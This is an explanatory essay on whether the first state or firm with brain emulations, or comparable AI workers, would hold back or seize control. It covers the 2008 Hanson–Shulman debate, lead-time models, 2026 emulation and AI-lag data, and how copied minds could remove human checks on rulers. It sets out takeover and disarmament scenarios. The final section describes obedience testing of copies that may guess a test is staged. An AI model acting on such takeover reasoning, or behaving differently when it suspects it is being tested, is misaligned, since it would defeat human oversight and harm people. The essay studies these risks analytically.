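# Would the First Power to Develop Digital Minds Restrain Itself or Seize Control?

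## The question and the 2008 exchange that posed it

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. If somebody does, the owner will be able to copy a skilled worker the way one copies a file, and could soon command millions of them. In November 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced technology, argued in the comments of a blog about what the first state or firm in that position would do. It might grow very rich and leave other powers their independence, or it might use its head start to disarm them all and take sole control of the world's resources. The exchange was sometimes heated, and they did not settle the question.

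### Minds that run as software

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software. The 2008 exchange was about emulations, which the participants called bots, ems or uploads.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches the brain's outputs, given the same inputs, by any internal means that work. An emulation produces the same outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters to a government that wants copies of a loyal engineer, because the copies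 have to behave as the engineer would in situations where nobody has observed the engineer.

An emulation consists of a program and a very large file that records the state of a brain. It matters for power mostly because it can be copied and sped up. More hardware is enough to run a second copy of a skilled engineer, without raising or training another person, and faster hardware makes an emulation think faster. In the comments under Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), the post that began the exchange, Shulman imagined an emulation that studies for a hundred subjective years in eight hours (a speedup of about 110,000) and then splits into a million copies. With a fixed amount of hardware, running emulations faster means running fewer of them, since one mind at a thousand times normal speed uses roughly as much computing power as a thousand minds at normal speed.

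The owner can also save the file and go back to it later. In a 2010 paper, Shulman pointed out that all copies of a saved version start with the same motives and loyalties. The owner can put some of them through staged situations and inspect their software directly. Copies might consent to deletion after a limited time, before experience made their values diverge.

The leader is the first state or firm to have cost-effective emulations, meaning ones that cost less to run than a human's wage for the same work. A rival is any other power that could catch up with the leader, resist it or retaliate. The lead is the leader's time advantage over its nearest rival. Seizure means using the lead to end all other powers' capacity to resist. It ranges from disarming them to killing their populations, and some of the heated disagreement in 2008 arose because people pictured opposite ends of that range.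 Restraint means leaving others their independence and a share of resources even though seizure might succeed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A leader could hold such an advantage and never use it, and a singleton could come about by treaty, without conquest.

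### The exchange

Hanson began with investors' incentives. He reasoned that an emulation costing more than any human wage would have little direct use, while exclusive rights to one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He predicted that once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try and most would fail. When one succeeded, investors would put much more money into the race. Because Hanson could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, he did not expect competitors to lose much time retooling, and he doubted that the lead project could be much more than a year ahead.

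He therefore could not see how, without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, a leader would get far enough ahead to take over the world. At most, he thought, a leading nation might dominate as Britain did after it started the Industrial Revolution. He added, in a single sentence, that "self-interest" would discourage the rich and powerful from "capricious devastation", as it always has.

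Shulman first challenged the claim about the lead. If the first project scanned people who shared an ideology and had the right expertise, there would be millions of experts with exactly the same aims instead of thousands for hire. They could buy up hardware, lobby governments and improve their own design. Copying one template is an easy way to build a cartel, and Hanson's forecast had depended on there being none. Shulman then described a national version, in which a state that holds much of the world's computing hardware runs a Manhattan Project for emulation and scans only able and loyal people. It tests the copies exhaustively, regularly restores them from old data, and gives them control of military robots. After a burst of very fast research, the copies extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton with the values of the national project and power far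 beyond anything Britain achieved.

Hanson did not believe the copies would stay loyal. He replied that a project seeking profit would pick people for their sanity and earning power, and that anyone who has watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions should doubt that copies would hold a cartel together. He allowed that an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project and suggested that everyone agree to avoid that. Shulman thought the profit motive was "a big if", because no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the firm in private hands. He added that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might also seize control, and even well-meaning people would have a reason to, since somebody else would get the chance if they released the technology.

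The two men then fell out over a quotation. Hanson wrote that Shulman found it obvious that self-interest would lead a power with an edge in the technology "to kill everyone else and get sole control over our future lightcone's natural resources". (Our future lightcone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, so its resources are all those our descendants could get to.) He compared Shulman to Dr. Strangelove and asked whether any social scientist found the claim remotely plausible. The phrase about killing is Shulman's, and Hanson put an ellipsis just before it. "Obvious" and "self-interest" are Hanson's words. The book that later collected the debate omits Shulman's original comment, so its readers see only Hanson's excerpt.

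Shulman answered that Hanson had misread him, and that he had been replying to the sentence about self-interest. A selfish ruler ordinarily spares outsiders because he can trade with them or tax them, which requires that they produce something worth having. Once their labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, he loses those reasons, and the matter in their bodies has more valuable uses. An already abusive group would then have little selfish reason to stop, though plenty of altruistic reasons would remain. Shulman expected most leaders to plan at first simply to disarm other humans and consolidate power, killing only as needed to prevent others from developing similar capabilities.

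The correction replaces a general massacre with a general disarmament, but it is less reassuring than it may sound. How much killing a leader "needs" depends on how hard the others resist and how easily they could build their own emulations, and Shulman put no limit on either.

James Miller, another economist, answered Hanson's call for a social scientist and said he found it plausible. He gave the example of ten people on an island with a fixed supply of food, where each lives longer if the others are dead. Shulman agreed up to a point. He would not be surprised if the top ten thousand members of North Korea's ruling party kept all future resources for themselves, if they could, rather than dividing them among everyone alive, since they would gain a millionfold. (With the 2008 world population, the gain would be about 670,000-fold.) A group that began with noble intentions might drift to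 the same position. Miller added that killing everyone would also make sense if attack became much easier than defence. Shulman disagreed, saying that this would lead only to disarming others and keeping them away from the technology.

Hanson then wrote a parody, a speech by someone convinced that the enemy is united and bent on annihilation. He said this was essentially Shulman's position, that peace is impossible because everyone assumes everyone else is already fighting a total war. Wars happen, Hanson said, but they are rare and getting rarer. Shulman denied thinking peace was impossible. He thought an arms race towards a winner-take-all technology, one that tends to give a single actor the option of becoming a singleton, could end well only through treaties backed by inspection or through trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred the treaties. He wrote that states with no material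 interest in peace will tend to be less peaceful, and that states that can safely disarm all others will tend to do so. They will also tend to give unclaimed resources to their own citizens or leaders.

Hanson replied that emulation resembles any other technology that displaces competitors by cutting costs, and that firms and nations would adopt it because it pays. He contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. He conceded to Miller that war can be beneficial, but said the question was whether anyone had good reasons to think it would be in this scenario. That is a fair question, and neither side had yet offered much more than a sketch of an answer.

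Shulman went on to post a model of how emulated researchers might speed up their own improvement, and Hanson soon published "Total Tech Wars", a post he had promised on the assumption of total war. Hanson had not changed his mind by 2011. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011) describes his live debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who had shared the blog with him and sided with Shulman. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had, and Hanson argued against this. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put little weight on the result, as contrarians usually win such debates.

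### Three questions in one quarrel

Part of the trouble was that the two men were answering several questions at once:

1. Could the leader seize control, given its lead and what its rivals could do about it?
2. Would it gain by doing so, compared with restraint?
3. Would the people in charge choose to?

Hanson's lead of about a year and his comparison with Britain bear on whether the leader could seize control. His next sentence, on self-interest, bears on whether the leader would gain by doing so, but he claims less there than he seems to. Devastation is capricious when it serves no purpose, and a leader that disarms its rivals to be safe from them has a purpose. Hanson could therefore be right about capricious devastation even if the leader seized everything.

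Shulman's argument about trade and taxes also has a gap. A ruler who can no longer profit from outsiders has lost a reason to spare them, but he still needs a reason to attack them. He might want their resources or fear that they will catch up, but an attack would be expensive and risky. Shulman named both motives without calculating whether they outweigh the risk. His point about wages also depends on timing, because human wages fall below subsistence only after emulations have become cheap and very numerous. If Hanson is right about the length of the lead, it may be over by then. A leader that wanted to use its lead might have to decide while foreigners were still worth trading with.

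A leader also might not choose the most profitable option. Some governments might pass up a profitable seizure out of conscience, or because their own officers refused to carry it out. Others might attack at a loss because they expected to be attacked, which was Hanson's worry about talk of total war. The incentive to seize control also depends on who "the leader" is. Shulman's North Korean example works because the ten thousand people who decide would also receive the gain. A democratic government would have to spread it over a whole electorate, so each voter's share would be far smaller.

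### Brain emulation in 2026

All of this assumes a technology that is still far off. To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity while alive, and a model that combines the two. Mapping has advanced the furthest. In September an international team published the largest whole-brain connectome, or wiring diagram, to date, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, even with AI. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that another large team, led from Harvard and Princeton, had published a map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord in June. Researchers next aim to map the brains of small fish.

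A connectome, or wiring diagram of a brain, leaves out much of what makes the brain work. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that it gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. He wrote this after hobbyists had flooded social media with videos of fly connectomes playing video games. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and reported that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement.

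The startup Eon Systems claims to have built a complete emulation of a fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, that drives a simulated body. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model rests on a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories because its connections never change with experience, as the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explained; the same defect would prevent an emulated engineer from learning a new job.

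Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has the biology right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The researchers concluded that the result was biologically meaningless, because worms have no legs, and that a model can produce realistic behaviour even when its biology is wrong.

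The work has barely begun for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped at the level of synapses is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck and says that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

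Max Schons, one of the report's authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human emulation "not in the next few years, but likely in the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. The two estimates are hardly independent, because a scientist from the institute worked on the same report. Emulation could also arrive sooner than they suggest. Schons changed his mind about the field partly because an AI tool had automated much of the proofreading, and better AI may shorten other steps.

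### What carries over to AI

Skilled labour can now be copied without brain emulation. AI systems write software and do a growing share of research, and their owners run as many copies as the hardware allows. Hanson had told his commenters that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, an assumption that no longer holds.

Much of the 2008 argument also applies to AI systems, because it depends only on the workers being software. AI systems can also be numerous, fast, or both, and their owners can save and restore them. Shulman's point about trade and taxes requires that machines do the work for less than a human needs to live on. Whether the machine began as a person makes no difference to the displaced worker or to a ruler deciding whether to protect him. The dispute about leaks and head starts also applies, but Hanson's figure of about a year does not,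 because he based it on how few ways of emulating a brain he could think of.

The claims about loyalty depend much more on the minds being human. Shulman's leader picks a person with a known record and copies that person. An AI system has no such original, so its developer has to train it to have the right motives and then test whether the training worked. Hanson's doubts about loyalty do not transfer to AI systems either, because his examples, twins and ideologues, are evidence about people. Nor does Yudkowsky's expectation that emulations, with all the usual human drives, would resent exploitation and slowly go insane. Emulations would also raise a sharper political problem. They would be copies of citizens and would soon outnumber everyone else, so a democracy would have to deny them the vote or hand them power, as Shulman saw. Few people would say that today's AI systems force that choice.

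People remain interested in emulation partly because human minds are familiar. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking while AI systems are overtaking it. If that turns out to be their use, the first power to have emulations will hold a different advantage from the one Hanson and Shulman discussed. Its rivals will probably already have millions of artificial workers, but they may not have workers whose motives they understand.

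## How large a lead could grow and how long it could last

In 2008 Hanson estimated that a rival would catch up with the leader in about a year. Whether a year is long enough to take over the world depends on how much the leader can do in that time, and Hanson and Shulman disagreed about that far more than about the length of the lead.

### Why Hanson expected a short lead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the posts, includes several of Hanson's arguments that a lead would be short. He expected a first success to draw money into the race even if it was too expensive to be useful, and he expected rivals to be working along similar lines already. He also argued that investors rarely tolerate ten years of losses, so projects would collapse and their rivals would learn what to avoid.

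The leader would still have to make its emulation cheap, which Hanson thought would take thousands of small improvements. Different teams might be the first to copy a mind faithfully, to sell one, and to cut costs much further. Regulators and customers could take months or years to accept the product. Meanwhile, information would leak, and it would leak faster once the product was on sale.

Hanson relied most on leakage because it also explained the size of past leads. He attributed life's vast lead over nonlife, and humans' vast lead over other animals, mainly to the difficulty of passing innovations across those boundaries. The first farmers and the first industrialists had far smaller leads because other people could copy them. A neighbouring tribe could take up farming by watching a farmer, which a chimpanzee cannot do. Hanson therefore took Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution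 as the most that a leading nation could hope for.

Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team showed the mouse to an audience of professionals in 1968. Engelbart had a large head start and planned to keep using his tools to improve them, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a small team doesn't have enough of them.

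Shulman answered that firms often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies keep them much longer when the people involved support the cause. Hanson did not deny this, having said only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. Both men could therefore accept a lead of some months. But Shulman thought an emulation project could do more with those months than Engelbart could, because it could have a large internal community of builders, which Engelbart lacked.

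### Shulman's growth model

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman 2008), the post that followed his first comments, Shulman described a project that puts its emulations to work on emulation. He used three quantities:

- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years that people or emulations have spent on improving the design.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
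- *e*, the efficiency, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project then has *h* × *e* researchers at work, and each adds one researcher-year per year. Efficiency depends on knowledge, so knowledge grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

More knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run. The same hardware can then run more of them, and they add knowledge faster.

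Shulman did not say how efficiency depends on knowledge, but the size and duration of a lead depend on that relationship. The simplest assumption is that *e* is proportional to *s* raised to some power *a*, so efficiency doubles *a* times each time the total amount of research doubles.

If *a* is below 1, knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially. With *a* = ½, it eventually grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *a* equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially and the doubling time stays constant. If *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. With *a* = 2 and knowledge initially growing at 50% a year, that date is two years away. A real project would reach physical limits before then, but its knowledge might grow a great deal first.

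Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need a different function *e*(*s*) for every amount of hardware, and that ten times the hardware would bring "an immediate explosion". The equations, which one reader asked for, do not quite support this. With *h* fixed over time, ten times the hardware produces the same growth curve ten times as fast, so a year of progress takes about five weeks. The exponent determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

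Hardware can give the leader a very large initial boost. Suppose that 5,000 people have worked on emulation for ten years, or 50,000 researcher-years, and a government then gives the project enough server farms to run five million emulations. In their first year, the emulations do a hundred times as much research as had been done before, even if efficiency never improves. If it does improve, with *a* = ½, efficiency after a year is 51 times what it was.

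The second year only doubles the leader's efficiency, though. If a rival starts a year late with the same hardware, the leader is 51 times as efficient on the day the rival starts, twice as efficient one year later, and 11% more efficient nine years later. Diminishing returns therefore allow an enormous advantage but make it brief, so a leader that meant to use it would have to do so almost at once.

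The model favors the leader by assuming that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. If the pace rises only with the square root of that number, a staff a thousand times larger works about 32 times as fast, and runaway growth requires *a* above 2. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, regardless of how many researchers there are.

Nobody knows the exponent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) proposed that everyone in the dispute write down a curve for the return on investment in self-improvement and state which historical observations would refute it. Neither side had done this in 2008.

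Hanson objected instead that the model rested on a "basic economic confusion". He argued that the leader gives up the rent it could earn on each emulation it keeps for research, and that rivals with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers wholesale while everybody else pays retail. Hanson is right if the leader rents emulations to anyone, because rivals can then hire the same researchers at the market price. If the leader refuses, rivals can't hire them even with borrowed money. The objection is therefore weaker against a leader that wants to stay ahead than against one that wants quick revenue.

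### What a year is worth

The power a lead gives depends on how much stronger the leader becomes during it, though people usually state leads in months. If both sides double their capability every *T* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival. For comparison, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the doubling time of national output in recent history at about 30 years.

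| Both sides double every | A 12-month lead is worth a factor of | Lead needed for a factor of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 | 300 years |
| 12 months | 2 | 10 years |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 years |
| 3 months | 16 | 30 months |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 10 months |

At today's rate of economic growth, a power one year ahead of its rival would have about 2% more output, which is too small an advantage to start a war over. If both economies doubled every month, a one-year lead would give it 4,096 times its rival's output.

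This is a problem for Hanson, who held both that leads would be short and that emulations would speed up the whole world economy. The faster the economy grows, the more each month of lead is worth. He could answer that copying would speed up too, shrinking leads in step, which is plausible once rivals have their own emulations. Until then, their engineers have to copy the leader's work at human speed, while the leader's emulations may be thinking a thousand times faster.

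Yudkowsky described an extreme case of this, in which the first state to have working emulated researchers leads by one day. He assumed that factories could already build things atom by atom, so that computers were powerful enough to run the first emulations at 10,000 times human speed, fitting more than a year of work into an hour. The emulations raise their speed tenfold in the first hour and tenfold again in the second, and by evening the rivals are centuries behind. Yudkowsky said he did not believe this would happen. He wanted to show that races become less stable as one organisation does more of the work of improvement itself, without waiting for suppliers.

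The factor in the table applies to whatever is doubling, which may not be military power. A state with 4,096 times its neighbour's research output could still lose its cities to that neighbour's old missiles. Yudkowsky conceded that nuclear arsenals would deter attacks with crude nanotechnology.

### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" argued that people can turn any big technology into a total war by expecting one. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology and described three kinds of landscape.

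On smooth ground, no competitor can take everything, even if all of them keep their work secret. On steep ground, a competitor that keeps its discoveries secret pulls ahead, and its lead compounds until it dominates the rest. If everybody shares, though, the leader contributes only a small part of the progress and cannot break away. Where there are cliffs, sharing doesn't prevent domination, because one competitor can make a single further discovery that lets it take over the world, or can quietly stop sharing while still reading everyone else's results.

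Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies applies only to steep technologies, where the outcome depends on whether people share, and whether they share depends on what they expect of each other. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen an argument for this. He said that every new technology lets some people win big, and that anyone who claims a particular one is far more winner-take-all than all the others needs "a damn good additional argument".

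Shulman's model gives a rough idea of what that argument would have to show. If *a* is below 1, a late starter with equal hardware eventually closes most of the gap. If *a* is 1, the leader's advantage stays the same size, and if *a* is above 1, it grows until it reaches a limit, unless rivals can copy what the leader learns. Brain emulation has an obvious way to produce a cliff, meaning a sudden jump in efficiency that rivals cannot quickly match.

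### Which technology arrives last

Emulating a brain requires a scanner that captures enough detail, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. These will not all be ready at the same time, and the size of the jump depends on which comes last.

If computing power is the last technology needed to emulate a human mind, rivals will have plenty of warning. Scientists will already have emulated mice and monkeys, and everyone will know that emulating a human requires better computers. The first human emulation will be slow and extremely expensive. If it costs a billion dollars and the price of computing halves every two years, the cost will take about twenty years to fall to a million. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will already be cheap, and the owner of the first working emulation may be able to run millions of copies within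 days.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded for this reason that the technology would be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slow. They suggested with less confidence that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The two suggestions can conflict. If brains have been scanned and computers are ready before neuroscience catches up, the last insight brings a sudden jump. Scanning brains before they are fully understood is compatible with a gradual start only if computing power arrives last.

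In their blog debate, Hanson conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit" if it made the last modelling breakthrough when emulations cost far less than human wages. Yudkowsky conceded that the first emulations would bring no special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the odds of each technology needed for brain emulation arriving last. In 100,000 random scenarios drawn from his guesses about each technology, computing power came last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the day they became possible, since emulations begin to compete with human workers at about a million dollars each. When computing power came last, a million dollars would buy between a thousandth of an emulation and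 one. When another technology came last, it would most often buy fewer than a thousand, but in some scenarios it would buy billions or more.

The odds are not very reliable. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and computing power in only 32%. He said that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model does show that gradual and explosive outcomes were both compatible with what a well-informed person believed in 2014.

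Since then the evidence has moved somewhat towards the explosive version. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI will take over the tracing and proofreading of brain images, leaving physical scanning as the bottleneck. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks regardless of spending. If this forecast is right, brain emulation will arrive in a world that already has abundant computing power. Sandberg noted that when scanning is the bottleneck, a few brains may serve as templates for a great many emulations. That would suit a ruler who wanted a uniform workforce.

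### Measured leads in AI

Nobody can measure a lead in brain emulation yet, so all the figures here are for AI systems, for which there are now several years of data. Some AI developers publish the finished parameters of their models, known as open weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Others keep their models closed and sell access over the internet. The time the best open model takes to match a closed one is a rough measure of how fast capability spreads in the industry.

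The delay has been well under Hanson's year. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average at around three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The four-month gap was about as large as the one Epoch AI found between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber capabilities, the group put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

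HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は?* summarises, in Japanese, a model-by-model comparison of open and proprietary models by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models. At release, the strongest open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the strongest open model on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

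Some of this is leakage of the kind Hanson described. In *On Kimi K3*, an essay on an earlier model in the same series, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model's Chinese developer had trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, but he thought this was far from the whole explanation. The newsletter Interconnects describes another channel, in which the leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new training data and practice environments, and their followers later buy the same things for much less.

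Hanson's guess about how long leads last looks good, but a lead that is short in months could still be large in capability. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now". Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared models using data on the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The lead is therefore about 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. That is a useful commercial advantage but a poor basis for seizing control of the world. If the doubling time fell to one month and the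 delay stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up in less than a year. But Epoch AI's averages rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, so it would be rash to count on their catching up so soon.

A determined leader might do better than these companies for several reasons. They sell access to their models, and a leader that sold nothing would give its rivals no outputs to train on. The comparison also covers only models that the public can use, so a company's true lead is longer if it keeps a better model to itself. And a rival that obtains the software still needs machines to run it, so in Shulman's terms a leak provides *e* but not *h*. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised processors, and Mozilla describes the model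 as open but beyond the means of most people who download it.

Emulations would almost entirely close one of these leaks. A rival could train an AI system on what an emulated engineer writes, but would get an imitation of the engineer and learn little about how to emulate a brain. Theft might become a worse leak, because whoever steals an emulated researcher's file gets the researcher, with everything that person knows about the project. Eckersley and Sandberg accordingly tied the danger of emulation to computer security, and thought the technology would be more destabilising if computing power proved easy to steal. Epoch AI reports that an open model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This suggests that a follower some months behind may be quite capable of breaking into the leader's computers.

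A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects fewer leaks once AIs do all the research, because no human will know the important secrets, human spies will have nobody to recruit, and the side that is further ahead will also have better defences. This is the best reply to Hanson's leakage argument, since it removes the people who did the leaking. It assumes that the machines keep secrets better than people do, which for emulations would depend on whose brains the leader had scanned.

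### Outgrowing everyone else

The leading power might not need to attack anyone to become dominant. Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until the rest of the world no longer mattered, without breaking any international norm. Its essay is about AI systems that can do all human work, but the mechanism depends only on labour that can be manufactured, which emulations would also provide.

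Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If output can buy more workers, who produce more output, the growth rate may rise with the size of the economy. Forethought uses the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. This is Shulman's runaway case with *a* = 2. If two economies begin with 60% and 40% of world output and do not trade, the smaller will have grown only two and a half times by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger will have 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it will have 98%. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, and the argument fails without that speed-up.

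A country or bloc that tries to go it alone needs more than half of world output to begin with, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, though it and its allies together already produce more than half. This threshold makes Hanson's upper bound much less reassuring than it sounded. Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, which was possible only because its share started small. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total, more than the half it would need.

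No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would hurt both sides. Forethought imagines a case in which it cuts each side's output to a third. The leader's share of total output would stay the same, and if economies were doubling every few weeks, it would soon recover its losses. The leader could also threaten to break off trade to get a deal that left it free to pull ahead. Some members of a winning bloc might hesitate for fear of being left behind later. If 51 of a hundred equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome that fear, and a single country need not have it, because its government can stop half the economy from seceding.

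The objection Forethought takes most seriously is Hanson's, that followers can copy what the leader has to discover. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, even though the sales would make it richer, and keep every robot and chip out of foreign laboratories that could take them apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would earn the most abroad, for example by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology, and it is unsure whether any country would make that effort. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its existing controls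 on chip exports to leave authoritarian states behind.

A slow route to dominance also gives other powers time to notice. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether they would use force to stop it, but a power that can see its share of the world economy falling towards 2% has an obvious motive to attack early.

Even a leader that outgrew everyone might not stay ahead, because technology presumably has limits, and the others could catch up once the leader reached them. Forethought describes how the leader could keep its advantage by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on the Earth, and nobody has claimed the rest. If countries divided it in proportion to their output when the leader produced 90% of the world's total, the leader would keep 90% of the solar system's energy even after the others had caught up technologically.

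## What copied minds add to a ruler's power

A leader that had outgrown every rival would still need someone to search foreign laboratories, guard captured ministries and watch the population after a seizure. Until now that work has required people, any of whom could refuse. Emulations might let a ruler manage without them.

### People who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on supporters. In 2008 Shulman pointed Hanson to *The Logic of Political Survival*, a book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which explains much of what rulers do by their need to keep a coalition of backers satisfied. An article in Fortune (2026) shows how tightly this need can constrain a ruler. When an autocracy opens its economy, party officials and officers fear that newly powerful outsiders will displace them. If those insiders are strong, the ruler can't risk losing their support, because they might stage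 a coup.

Ordinary officials and soldiers can also check a ruler's power. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes bureaucrats who work slowly, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

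The check is unreliable, since soldiers and policemen have carried out many terrible orders. But a ruler has to pay for obedience and can never be certain of getting it. In the October 2026 essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes that the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to start a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, and their states govern badly.

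### From one loyal officer to an army

Copying would change this through the four steps of the national project Shulman described in 2008. The ruler first chooses whom to scan. An ordinary army needs hundreds of thousands of recruits, so their loyalty is roughly average. An army of copies needs only one suitable person, so the ruler can search the whole country for someone both able and devoted, and largely avoid having to choose between loyalty and competence.

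The ruler then tests the copies. An ordinary army can stage a mutiny to see what a recruit does, but the recruit will remember it. A copy started from a saved file remembers none of the earlier trials, so the tester can run the same scenario thousands of times with small changes. If 3,000 trials produce no refusal, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one copy in a thousand would refuse in similar situations. In an army of a million, that still allows for up to a thousand refusals. This estimate holds only if the copies believe the trials are real. The person scanned will probably have known that copies face staged tests, so a copy ordered to fire on a crowd may fire because it guesses that the crowd is simulated, which would be weak evidence that it would fire on a real one.

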